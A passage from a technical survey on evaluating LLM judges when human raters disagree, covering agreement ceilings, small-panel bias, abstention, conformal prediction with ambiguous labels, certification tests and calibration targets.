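| 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 100% |

The judge that matches the pool's majority on 95% of 70/30 items would thus score about 76% against three-rater majorities. On 80/20 items, a perfect judge's agreement could truthfully be reported as about 90% with three-rater majorities or 80% with individual raters.

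In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), people and language models classified 240 texts as dovish, hawkish or not relevant. Individual models agreed with individual raters on 62.5% to 75% of texts, and pairs of raters agreed with each other on 67% to 68%. Agreement between the models' majority vote and the human consensus was 78.8%. This figure is not comparable with the 67% to 68% between single raters, because both the human and the model labels were aggregated.

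Averaging scores has a similar effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts scored responses on several scales. Their agreement on the hardest scale was κ = 0.40, but LLM judges reached at least 0.63 against the experts' average score. According to the paper, this does not show that the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

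### Small panels overstate consensus

Averaging the majority share on each item gives a good estimate of $C$ if the shares are exact. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that the corresponding estimate of the lowest possible error for binary labels is then unbiased. But with only a few raters per item, the shares are far from exact, and the average tends to overestimate $C$ because it counts chance majorities as agreement.

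Suppose the pool is evenly split and three raters vote. They are unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise, so the average majority share is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%,$$

although the true share is 50%. In general, three raters overstate the larger share $m$ by $(1-m)^2$ on average, which is 9 points on a 70/30 item and 1 point on a 90/10 item. With four or five raters, an evenly split item still shows an average majority share of about 69%.

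Inoshita shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion, has about 3.4 raters per text. With the labels grouped into seven categories, the classifier under test scored 61%. The simple estimate of the single-rater ceiling is 74%, 13 points higher, but an estimator designed for small samples gives 61%, which would mean the classifier has already reached the ceiling.

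Careless labels create the opposite problem by making people look more divided than they are. When Inoshita adjusted the simple estimate for random labelling noise, the ceiling rose from 74% to 80%. The higher ceiling applies to matching the raters' views without their slips, not to matching the labels as recorded. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that corrupted soft labels can give a badly wrong estimate even when perfectly calibrated.

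For binary labels, the range calculated from $A$ is safer to report. Panels of any size give an unbiased estimate of how often two raters agree, so the range avoids the small-panel bias, though it still has sampling error.

### When abstention makes a target feasible

No judge that must answer every item can reach a target above $C$. Zheng and colleagues found that humans agreed with each other 81% of the time on chatbot comparisons without ties, which puts the ceiling $C$ between 81% and 89% for those comparisons. If current raters and responses are similar to those in that study, no judge could agree with individual raters on 90% of such comparisons without abstaining on some.

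Abstention can raise the ceiling because only accepted items count. In the case with 64% unanimous and 36% evenly split items, a perfect judge could accept all the unanimous items and 16 of the 36 evenly split ones in every hundred. It would then agree with a random rater on $(64 + 8)/80 = 90\%$ of accepted items. So a 90% target is feasible, but only if the judge accepts at most 80% of items.

If raters split 90/10 on every item, abstaining on some items can't raise the maximum possible agreement above 90%, so a 95% target is infeasible at any acceptance rate. More generally, the highest feasible acceptance rate comes from accepting items in descending order of majority share until the average share of the accepted items falls to the target. A target above the largest majority share on any item can't be met.

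A certificate also requires a target somewhat below the ceiling. When both are 90%, even a perfect judge will usually fail the binomial test, as it does when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on ChatArena responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from another. It accepted 91% of items for a target of 75%, 55% for a target of 85% and 32% for a target of 90%. Part of this fall reflects the judges' own weaknesses. The researchers collected new human labels to see whether items that divide raters also contributed.

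### Do judges abstain where people disagree?

Jung and colleagues sampled 600 ChatArena comparisons and recruited 21 annotators who had passed a qualification test, with three to five labelling each comparison. At a target of 90%, the average majority share was 0.902 on accepted items and 0.815 on items where the judges abstained, a highly significant difference. The two groups of items didn't differ significantly in how similar the paired responses were in length or wording, so the judges don't seem to abstain merely because two responses look alike.

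The shares themselves need careful reading, because panels this small inflate them. Annotators who tossed coins would produce an average share of 0.75 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of four or five. The 0.815 on abstained items is not far above that. Converting the shares gives a clearer picture:

| | Accepted items | Abstained items |
|---|---|---|
| Average majority share | 0.902 | 0.815 |
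| Pairwise agreement, if every item had three raters | 80% | 63% |
| Single-rater ceiling, if every item had three raters | 80–89% | 63–75% |
| Single-rater ceiling, if every item had five raters | 84–90% | 70–80% |

The check therefore supports the claim that abstention removes items on which annotators are divided. The difference in pairwise agreement may be about twice the difference in majority shares. But the check also suggests that people disagree about many of the accepted items, so even a perfect judge would probably agree with one of these annotators on less than 90% of them.

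Yet at the 90% target, the cascade agreed with ChatArena's original labels, each from one person, on 90.1% of accepted items. If the original voters were as divided as the new annotators, nearly every accepted item would have to split about 90/10, and the judges would have to pick the majority side every time. It seems more likely that the original voters were less divided on these items, or that sampling error lowered the estimated ceiling of 0.902. The standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point if the cascade accepted about a third of the 600 comparisons.

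### How close are current judges to the ceiling?

Several recent papers report both judge–human and human–human agreement on the same task. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional work, using pass/fail criteria such as computed values and required fields. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) has an automated grader and two people check answers. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asks people and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which of two research ideas is better, with ties allowed. The table also shows the range that each human–human rate implies for the single-rater ceiling, ignoring sampling error.

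| Source and task | Human–human | Judge–human | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA*, factual criteria | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8–99.9% |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, random sample | 92.7% | 90.6% and 92.9% | 93–96% |
| The same grader, full set of 125 requests | 85.8% | 86.6% and 87.9% | 86–92% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, rubric violations | 88.9% | 86.7% | 89–94% |
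| *Jawboning the Fed*, three labels | 67–68% | 62.5–75% | 67–82% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover*, ties allowed | 44.0% | 63.7% and 65.0% | 44–60% |

On factual criteria, people almost never disagree, so disagreement explains almost none of the judge's shortfall. *MKA* calls the human rate a ceiling, which is nearly correct here because $A$ and $C$ are almost equal when raters are close to unanimous. On the full set of 125 requests in the question-answering study, the grader agreed with each person slightly more often than the people agreed with each other. This is compatible with a ceiling several points higher, but the differences are well within sampling error because there were only about 120 comparisons.

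On research ideas, both judges scored above the highest ceiling that 44% human agreement allows, but the human rate is an imprecise estimate. Its 95% interval runs from 30% to 58%, and a true rate of 58% would allow a ceiling of 74%. Inoshita recommends treating a score above the ceiling as a warning about the estimate rather than as evidence of superhuman performance. Most of the disagreements in *Distill, Debate, Discover* involved ties. Two people avoided opposite preferences in 90% of comparisons, and a person and a judge avoided them in 90% to 93%.

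The treatment of ties also affects the figures in *GDPval* (2025), where professionals compared AI and human work products. Its grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. When one rating was a tie and the other a preference, the pair counted as half an agreement. Both rates were highest for weaker AI models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. The highest agreement a judge can reach may therefore fall as AI systems improve, and a developer could mistake this for the judge getting worse.

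The ceiling also depends on the instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves, without discussing hard cases, and compared their labels with those of 13 language models. The recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the two rates rose and fell together across studies. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, agreement increased among people and between people and models. Developers may therefore be able to raise a low ceiling by defining the labels better.

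Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little empirical basis for preferring careful human coders on grounds of quality. Their results do show that a model's disagreement with one coder is weak evidence of a mistake. But matching the rate at which humans agree with each other is a modest standard on texts that divide coders, because the best possible judge would exceed it.

### Where raters agree but the judge doesn't

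If disagreement between people explains a judge's shortfall, the judge should do well on items where people agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge classified how AI responses handle a user's objection. On one four-way label, the judge and an expert reached κ = 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions between categories. But on responses where both experts chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four categories into two. The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with a κ of 0.52, and the 100 responses that both experts labelled may not be typical of the 320 behind that κ. Still, the 44.9% match rate suggests that the judge used the categories differently from the experts, which the similar κ values did not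 show.

Rating scales can have the same problem. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, the judge's agreement score was only 0.63 on the full scale, but 0.93 when the ratings were reduced to two categories. The judge usually picked the same side of the scale as the raters, but often a different point on it.

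The direction of the disagreements can also help identify their cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studies whether models agree with users when they shouldn't. Its three annotators agreed on 93.7% of pairwise comparisons, and the LLM grader reached κ = 0.840 against their majority. The grader flagged all 131 responses that the majority had flagged as inappropriate, so every disagreement was a response that the grader flagged and the majority did not. Divided raters alone would not produce such a one-sided pattern. The grader was applying a broader definition of "inappropriate" than the annotators, which a developer could try to correct by changing its instructions.

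## What can be guaranteed when an item has no single right label?

A prediction set can hold more than one label, so it can show that raters are divided. Whether it does depends on the calibration labels. If a developer calibrates on majority labels, a judge that always predicts the majority label can return a single label for every item, even when the votes were close.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of coverage. Voted coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the label that won the vote. Aggregated coverage is the probability that it contains a label drawn from the raters' combined opinions. If 70% of raters chose A and 30% chose B, the set {A} has 100% voted coverage and 70% aggregated coverage on that item. When each rater gives one label, aggregated coverage is the single-rater target applied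 to prediction sets.

Stutz and colleagues built a toy dataset with three classes. Each class generates points in a plane around its own centre, and the three clouds overlap, so a point in the middle could have come from any of them. Because they built the data, they know the exact probability of each class at every point, and they treat these probabilities as the shares of raters who would choose each class. A large panel would therefore always vote for the most probable class. They calibrated a small neural network on these votes with a target of 95%. Its prediction sets contained the voted class 95% of the time, but contained the class that had generated the point significantly less often.

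The sets are too small because a good classifier gives the voted class a fairly high probability even on ambiguous points. The score $1 - \hat p(y \mid x)$ of the voted class is therefore low, which keeps the threshold low and shuts out the less probable classes. Suppose the three classes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% on every item, and the classifier reports exactly these numbers. Every voted label then scores 0.5, so $\hat q = 0.5$ and each set contains only the top class. These sets cover every vote but only half of the individual labels. Calibration on individual labels with a 90% target would raise $\hat q$ to 0.8 and bring in all three classes. (Einbinder and colleagues saw the opposite on CIFAR-10H, where coverage was too high, because they calibrated on single annotators and tested against the majority.)

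### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

To guarantee aggregated coverage, Stutz and colleagues calibrate on labels sampled from the raters' opinions:

1. For each calibration item $x_i$, turn the ratings into a distribution $\pi_i$. If each rater gave one label, $\pi_i(y)$ is the share of the item's raters who chose $y$.
2. Draw $m$ pseudo-labels from $\pi_i$ and compute the score of each one. With $n$ items, this gives $mn$ scores.
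3. Let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha)\,m(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. With $n = 500$, $m = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 4,509th of 5,000.
4. For a new item, include every label with a score of at most $\hat q$.

With $m = 1$, this is ordinary split conformal prediction with one randomly chosen opinion per item, so the usual guarantee of $1-\alpha$ applies. But the threshold depends on which opinions are drawn. In the toy example, coverage varied noticeably between draws, and a larger $m$ reduced the variation, especially when the calibration set was small. With $m = 10$, average coverage of the true class reached the 95% target.

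Stutz and colleagues stress that the guarantee concerns the raters' aggregated opinions, not the truth behind them. In medicine, the patient has an actual condition, and the doctors may all be wrong about it. When raters choose between two chatbot responses, there may be nothing beyond their opinions for the judge to match.

If an item's three raters are random members of the pool, then picking one of the three at random is equivalent to picking a random member of the pool. So with simple shares as $\pi_i$, the guarantee holds for a new randomly drawn rater even if each calibration item has only one rating. But the guarantee is an average over raters as well as items, so sets with 90% coverage could leave out the labels chosen by a tenth of the raters on every item.

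### Skin conditions

The main case study used 1,949 dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists gave each case a ranked list of plausible diagnoses, often with ties. Stutz and colleagues gave a dermatologist's first-ranked group of diagnoses a weight of 1, the second group 1/2 and the third 1/3. They split each weight equally within its group, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. A dermatologist who ranked eczema first, with psoriasis and ringworm tied for second, would contribute about 67% to eczema and 17% to each of the others.

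The coverage target was 73% because the classifier's top three guesses included the voted condition in about that share of cases. (The paper's abstract gives the target as 72%.) After calibration on votes, the sets covered only 62% of the aggregated opinion in one split of the data, and over 100 splits they fell short of the target by about 10 percentage points on average. In one of the paper's examples, the sets omitted melanoma although experts had listed it. Monte Carlo calibration with $m = 10$ reached 73% coverage on average, and the mean set size rose from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

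The size of the shortfall depends on the weights. A ranked list also records one dermatologist's own doubts, so a label drawn from these distributions isn't necessarily any doctor's first choice. Counting only first choices could make the shortfall smaller or larger.

A judge with two labels achieves aggregated coverage by returning {A, B} more often. If raters split 70/30 on every item, a single label covers at most 70% of them, so a 90% target allows single labels on at most a third of items. Those labels would still contradict at least 30% of raters.

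### Is the guarantee 1−α or 1−2α?

With several pseudo-labels per item, the calibration scores and the new score are no longer exchangeable. If each calibration item has ten pseudo-labels, its ten scores tend to resemble one another, while the new item contributes a single score. Shuffling all the scores would break up these groups of ten and so change the scores' joint distribution.

Stutz and colleagues get around this with p-values. Take the first pseudo-label of every item, and you have an ordinary calibration set with one label per item. The same goes for the second, and so on up to $m$. For a new item's label with score $s$, the $j$-th of these sets gives

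$$P_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_{ij} \geq s\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of item $i$'s $j$-th pseudo-label. Each $P_j$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The Monte Carlo procedure includes a label exactly when the average of its $m$ p-values exceeds $\alpha$. But an average of dependent p-values can be small more often than a single one, and the general result is that it is at most $\alpha$ with probability up to $2\alpha$. So the proven coverage is only $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a 90% target, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to $1-\alpha$.

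They recover a tighter guarantee by setting aside $n'$ of the calibration items to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-value, then using that estimate to correct it. The correction includes an allowance for sampling error of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n')}$, and the resulting guarantee is $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$ if the items are independent. This needs a lot of data, because the method adds the allowance to every estimated p-value and includes every label whose result exceeds $\alpha$. With 250 items set aside and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance is 0.103, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ every set would contain every label.

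*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) instead uses an e-value, a nonnegative random quantity with an expected value of at most 1. The paper's e-value is the new label's score divided by the average of all scores, including the new one. Under exchangeability its expected value is exactly 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Unlike p-values, e-values remain valid when averaged, whatever the dependence between them, so averaging over the $m$ calibration sets preserves the full $1-\alpha$ coverage guarantee.

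The drawback of e-values is that they produce larger sets. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the method excludes a label only if its score is about ten times the average. If the score is $-\ln \hat p(y \mid x)$ and averages 0.4, the method drops a label only when the judge gives it a probability below 2%. Gauthier and colleagues tested e-values and Monte Carlo calibration, which uses p-values, on 857 ambiguous images from CIFAR-10H with a target coverage of 70%. Monte Carlo calibration gave about 70% coverage, while e-values gave about 90% with larger sets. They say it is an open problem why the p-value method achieves higher coverage than its proof guarantees.

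A rank argument seems to settle this, at least when every item has the same number of pseudo-labels. If we also drew $m$ labels for the new item, including the label to be covered, all $n+1$ items would have $m$ scores each. Swapping two items, or two draws within an item, would leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the label's score would be equally likely to take any of the $m(n+1)$ ranks. It would fall among the lowest $\lceil (1-\alpha)m(n+1) \rceil$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The real procedure does not use the new item's other $m-1$ scores, but leaving them out cannot raise the label's rank, so its score is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

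Gauthier and colleagues point out that the factor of two is needed for arbitrary p-values. The p-values here have more structure, so a developer who wants coverage of individual opinions can use plain Monte Carlo calibration without doubling the error. E-values are still useful because they let the developer choose $\alpha$ after seeing the data, for example to cap the size of the sets.

### Predicting the whole label distribution

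A set of labels can't distinguish an item on which raters split 55/45 from one on which they split 80/20, since {A, B} may be the right set for both. Some conformal methods therefore predict a set of possible label distributions. Statisticians call such a set a credal set and usually require it to be convex.

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) starts from a model that predicts the share of raters who choose each label. In one version, the score of a calibration item is the total variation distance between the predicted and observed shares. With two labels, A and B, this is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares for A. The threshold $\hat q$ is the usual quantile of these scores. If the model predicts that 70% of raters prefer A and $\hat q = 0.15$, the credal set runs from 55% to 85%. It contains the new item's observed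 distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair has labels from 100 people, and an earlier panel of five had disagreed on every pair. With 500 calibration items, average coverage matched or exceeded the target.

Few developers have 100 raters per item, and here the size of the panel matters a great deal. The guarantee is for the shares that a panel of the same size would show, and these can be far from the shares in the pool. Suppose every item splits 70/30 in the pool and the judge predicts this perfectly. At a 90% target, the sampling noise alone gives these credal sets:

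| Raters per item | Predicted range for A's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100% |
| 5 | 40–100% |
| 100 | 62–78% |

All three ranges contain the true 70%, but the first is useless. Javanmardi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per item. The credal sets covered the true distribution at the target rate in almost all settings, even with one label per item, and the threshold shrank as labels were added. Their explanation is that a model trained on noisy shares still learns roughly the true shares, so its predictions are closer to the true shares than to the noisy ones.

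An overconfident judge can break this pattern. Suppose 95% of raters prefer A on every item and the judge predicts 100%. With one rating per item, that rating is treated as the observed distribution and matches the prediction 95% of the time, so $\hat q$ is almost certainly 0 at a 90% target. The credal set then contains only unanimity for A, which excludes the true 95/5 split on every item.

To guarantee coverage of the true distribution, Javanmardi and colleagues assume bounded noise, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the score computed from the observed shares is within $\epsilon$ of the score computed from the true ones. The developer then calibrates at the slightly stricter level $(\alpha-\delta)/(1-\delta)$ and adds $\epsilon$ to the threshold. They leave the choice of $\epsilon$ open but suggest that classical statistics may help when the shares come from counting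 annotators. For two labels and $r$ independent raters, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2r)}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, this adds 14 percentage points on each side with 100 raters. With five raters it adds 61 points, which rules out almost nothing.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, work with a related construction called a plausibility region, which comes from an early version of the Monte Carlo paper. It contains every distribution $\pi$ for which

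$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a low quantile of the same sum on the calibration items. They prove that the region is a credal set, and it contains the new item's distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

This score is poor at telling divided items from unanimous ones. The sum is largest when $\pi$ puts all its weight on the label the judge rates most likely, so every non-empty region includes unanimity for that label. If a judge correctly predicted a 70/30 split on every item, its region would run from 70% to 100% for the majority label. Caprio and colleagues use the regions to separate uncertainty that more data could remove from ambiguity in the item itself, which they measure by the lowest entropy in the region. A unanimous distribution has zero entropy, so with this score the measured ambiguity is always zero, as they report for both skin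 cases they discuss. A distance-based score like that of Javanmardi and colleagues avoids this problem.

Caprio and colleagues also turn a region back into a set of labels by taking the smallest set that has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ under every distribution in the region. A label drawn from the item's distribution is in this set with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, which is about 90% if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. In their experiments, coverage exceeded the target. They acknowledge that they treat the label distributions in the calibration set as accurate, which may not be true in practice.

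| Method | What the prediction covers | Guaranteed probability | Effect of having few raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on votes | The panel's winning label | $1-\alpha$ | The winner may differ from the pool's |
| Monte Carlo, $m$ pseudo-labels | One label drawn from the raters' opinions | $1-2\alpha$ in the paper, $1-\alpha$ by the rank argument | None on validity, if raters are random draws from the pool |
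| Monte Carlo with corrected p-values | The same | $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$ | The same, but it needs many items |
| E-values | The same | $1-\alpha$ | The same, with larger sets |
| Credal sets and plausibility regions | The whole label distribution | $1-\alpha$ | They cover the panel's shares, and the pool's only under a noise assumption |

All of these probabilities are averages over calibration sets and items.

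### Certifying a pairwise judge against several raters

Developers of pairwise judges usually want to bound the disagreement risk among accepted verdicts, but none of these methods does that. Work on LLM judges has mostly applied conformal prediction to other problems. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Robust Conformal Consensus* construct intervals for a judge's numeric scores, but both define coverage by a single true score per item. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) comes closer by applying conformal prediction to individual annotators' labels in content moderation, and its framework can also group annotators. But it uses the resulting scores to profile how models and annotators diverge, not to certify verdicts.

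The two procedures below combine the idea of aggregated coverage with the test of Jung and colleagues. They are derived from standard statistics, but none of the papers above tests them.

**One rater per item.** For each calibration item, the developer picks one of its raters at random and uses that person's choice as the reference label, then runs the binomial test and fixed-sequence search as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets and draws, the rate at which accepted verdicts differ from a randomly drawn rater's choice will be at most $\alpha$. The developer must make the draw once and keep it, because redrawing until the judge passes would invalidate the test. This procedure throws away most of the ratings, but it is simple and exact.

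Developers can use all raters while keeping items as the sampling unit. For each accepted item, they compute the share of its raters who disagree with the verdict, then average these shares over items. The average estimates the same disagreement risk with less noise. Pooling all ratings instead would give too much weight to items with more raters. These are often contested items, because developers collect extra ratings on them.

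It is tempting to treat 200 items with five ratings each as 1,000 independent observations and run the binomial test on those. That overstates the evidence, because ratings of the same item tend to go the same way. If the judge picks the clearly worse response, all five raters will contradict it, and the five disagreements are evidence of one bad verdict. With $n$ items, $r$ raters per item and a correlation of $w$ between two raters' disagreements with the judge on the same item, the ratings are worth about

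$$\frac{nr}{1+(r-1)w}$$

independent ones.

Suppose raters unanimously support the judge on 80% of accepted items and split evenly on the other 20%. The true disagreement risk is 10%, and $w$ is about 0.44, so 1,000 ratings give only as much information as 360 independent ones. The table compares ways to test this judge against a 10% target at $\delta = 0.1$. Since the judge's risk is exactly at the limit, a valid test should pass it at most 10% of the time.

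| Test on 200 accepted items | Highest observed disagreement that passes | Chance that this judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater per item, binomial test | 7.0% | 9% |
| Five raters, averaged within items, normal approximation | About 8% | Slightly above 10% |
| Five raters, averaged within items, Hoeffding's inequality | About 5.8% | Under 1% |
| 1,000 ratings counted as independent, binomial test | 8.7% | About 22% |

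The third row uses the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any average of independent numbers between 0 and 1. Counting ratings as independent more than doubles the failure rate. If the five raters always agreed, the failure rate would be about 28%. Sampling pseudo-labels and counting those would be even worse, because a developer can draw thousands from the same five opinions without learning anything new.

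The extra raters raise the permitted disagreement only from 7% to about 8%, and even this gain requires an approximation that slightly exceeds the allowed failure rate. The exact Hoeffding bound does not account for how much the items vary, so it is stricter than the test with one rater. If the only goal is to certify agreement with a random rater, a fixed budget is generally better spent on labelling more items once than on labelling the same items repeatedly. Repeated ratings are still needed to find out how divided the raters are.

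Both procedures also assume that ratings of different items are independent. If the same five people rate every item, their habits affect every rating in the calibration set, and the certificate applies to those five rather than to the pool of raters.

A single-rater certificate also limits how often the judge contradicts the majority. If accepted verdicts differ from a random rater's choice at most 10% of the time, at most 20% of them can contradict the majority, because a random rater disagrees with each such verdict more than half the time. High agreement with the majority guarantees much less about agreement with individual raters, as the earlier example with 70/30 splits showed.

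## What should the judge's confidence be calibrated to?

The tests described so far work with any confidence score, because they only use it to decide which items to accept. But people also read the score directly. A confidence of 60% is supposed to mean that about 60% of verdicts with that score are right. When raters disagree, whether that holds depends on what counts as right.

A judge is calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

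$$P\big(f(x) = y \,\big|\, c(x) = p\big) = p.$$

The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ items into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose raters split 60/40 on every item and the judge always picks the majority label with 60% confidence. Against the majority labels of the whole pool, it is always right, so its ECE is 0.4. Against randomly drawn raters, it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. If it reported 100% confidence instead, the two errors would swap. At 60% confidence, the judge matches the majority of three randomly drawn raters about 65% of the time and the majority of five about 68% of the time, so its ECE is about 0.05 and 0.08, respectively.

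### The argument against the majority

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration to the majority makes no sense when people disagree. They hold that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the exact share of people who would choose each label. This classifier always picks the majority label, so its accuracy against the majority is 100%, but its average confidence is the average majority share, which is the single-rater ceiling $C$. Its ECE is therefore $1 - C$, which grows as people disagree more.

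They checked this on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI sentence pairs that come from SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. For each pair, the oracle used the share of the 100 raters who chose each label as its probabilities. They compared it with RoBERTa, a small language model they had fine-tuned on SNLI, before and after temperature scaling. This common fix divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It can make all predictions less extreme but never changes which label ranks first.

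| | Accuracy against the majority | ECE against the majority | Mean distance from the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removed about four fifths of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15% of its distance from the human shares. It left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer with almost exactly correct predictions.

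The distance in the last column is one of three measures that Baan and colleagues propose in place of ECE:

- The entropy error is the entropy of the judge's distribution minus that of the human one. It shows whether the judge is as undecided as people are, but not whether it favours the same label. A judge that predicts 60/40 for B when people split 60/40 for A has an entropy error of zero.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the judge puts all the labels in the same order as people do. A prediction of 90/10 passes when people split 60/40.
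- The distribution error, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0.2 in the first example and 0.3 in the second.

To find out how small the distribution error could realistically get, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used those shares as the prediction. Two such samples had nearly identical error distributions, while both versions of RoBERTa had far more large errors. (The 20 votes are among the 100 they are compared with, which flatters them slightly.)

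A simpler solution to the oracle's problem is to keep ECE and use randomly drawn raters as the reference, which reduces the oracle's error to zero. But a judge can also have zero error even if it reports the same confidence for every item. Suppose raters unanimously support the verdict on half of the items and split evenly on the other half. A judge that always reports 75% is perfectly calibrated to individual raters, yet it is 25 points off on every item. Detecting this requires an item-level measure, which needs many ratings per item.

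### When the majority is the right target

The oracle looks badly calibrated because its 60% estimates the share of raters who choose A, but ECE scores it as the probability of matching the majority. Anyone who knows the split also knows the majority, and could report 100% confidence in matching it. The result shows that the share and the probability are different numbers, not that confidence about the majority is meaningless.

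The second number is the useful one when a single decision has to follow from what most people think. For example, a platform has to either keep a comment or remove it. Guerdan and colleagues note that the creators of Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, use a cutoff of 0.5 to class comments as toxic or not. Under such a rule, a 60/40 split and a 95/5 split lead to the same decision, so the platform needs to know how likely the judge is to be on the right side of the cutoff.

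The probability that a random rater chooses A and the probability that A is the majority label can't be calculated from each other. Suppose a judge can tell that 60% of raters would choose A on one item, but can tell only that the share on another item is equally likely to be 45% or 75%. A random rater has a 60% chance of choosing A on either item, but A is certain to be the majority label on the first and has only an even chance on the second.

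The majority label is also the wrong target for some single decisions. If a platform removes any comment that at least 20% of people find toxic, it needs an estimate of that percentage. It can't determine from the judge's confidence in the majority label whether the minority is 5% or 35%.

### What one rating per item can teach

To train or choose a judge that predicts shares, a developer needs a loss that rewards accurate shares. Let $q$ be the judge's predicted distribution and $y$ one rater's label. Log loss is $-\ln q_y$, and the Brier score is the sum over labels of $(q_k - \mathbb{1}[y=k])^2$, where the indicator is 1 for the label the rater chose and 0 for the others. If the rater is a random draw from a pool with label distribution $p$, the expected values are

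$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + H(p), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if $q = p$. The judge can influence only the first term of each formula, so both losses are lowest when it reports the label distribution. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

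On an item where raters split 60/40 between A and B, the expected losses are:

| Reported probability of A | Log loss, one random rating | Brier score, one random rating | DistCE, one random rating | Brier score, pool's majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

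The last column shows that majority labels reward a report of 100%, so a judge trained on them learns to predict which answer most raters chose, but not what share of raters chose it.

DistCE has the same effect when there is only one rating. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, and honest reports do minimise it when the reference is the full distribution. With a single rating, however, the best report is 100% for the most common label. With five raters drawn from a pool that splits 70/30, the best report is 80% rather than 70%. This hardly matters with the 100 ratings that Baan and colleagues used, but it makes DistCE a poor choice for ordinary datasets.

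The Brier score and log loss work with one rating per item because the error from using a single rating averages out over many items. A model that minimises the average loss has to move its probabilities towards the share of raters who would choose each label, even though no single rating shows how raters split. The same ratings can be used to compare two judges. The terms that depend only on the raters are equal for both, so the difference between the judges' average Brier scores estimates the difference between their average squared distances from the raters' label distributions.

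However, a single rating can't verify the prediction for an item, because a rating of A is compatible with any share of A ratings above zero. Even if 60% of the ratings are A across all items with a prediction of 60%, raters could split 90/10 in favour of A on half of those items and 30/70 on the other half.

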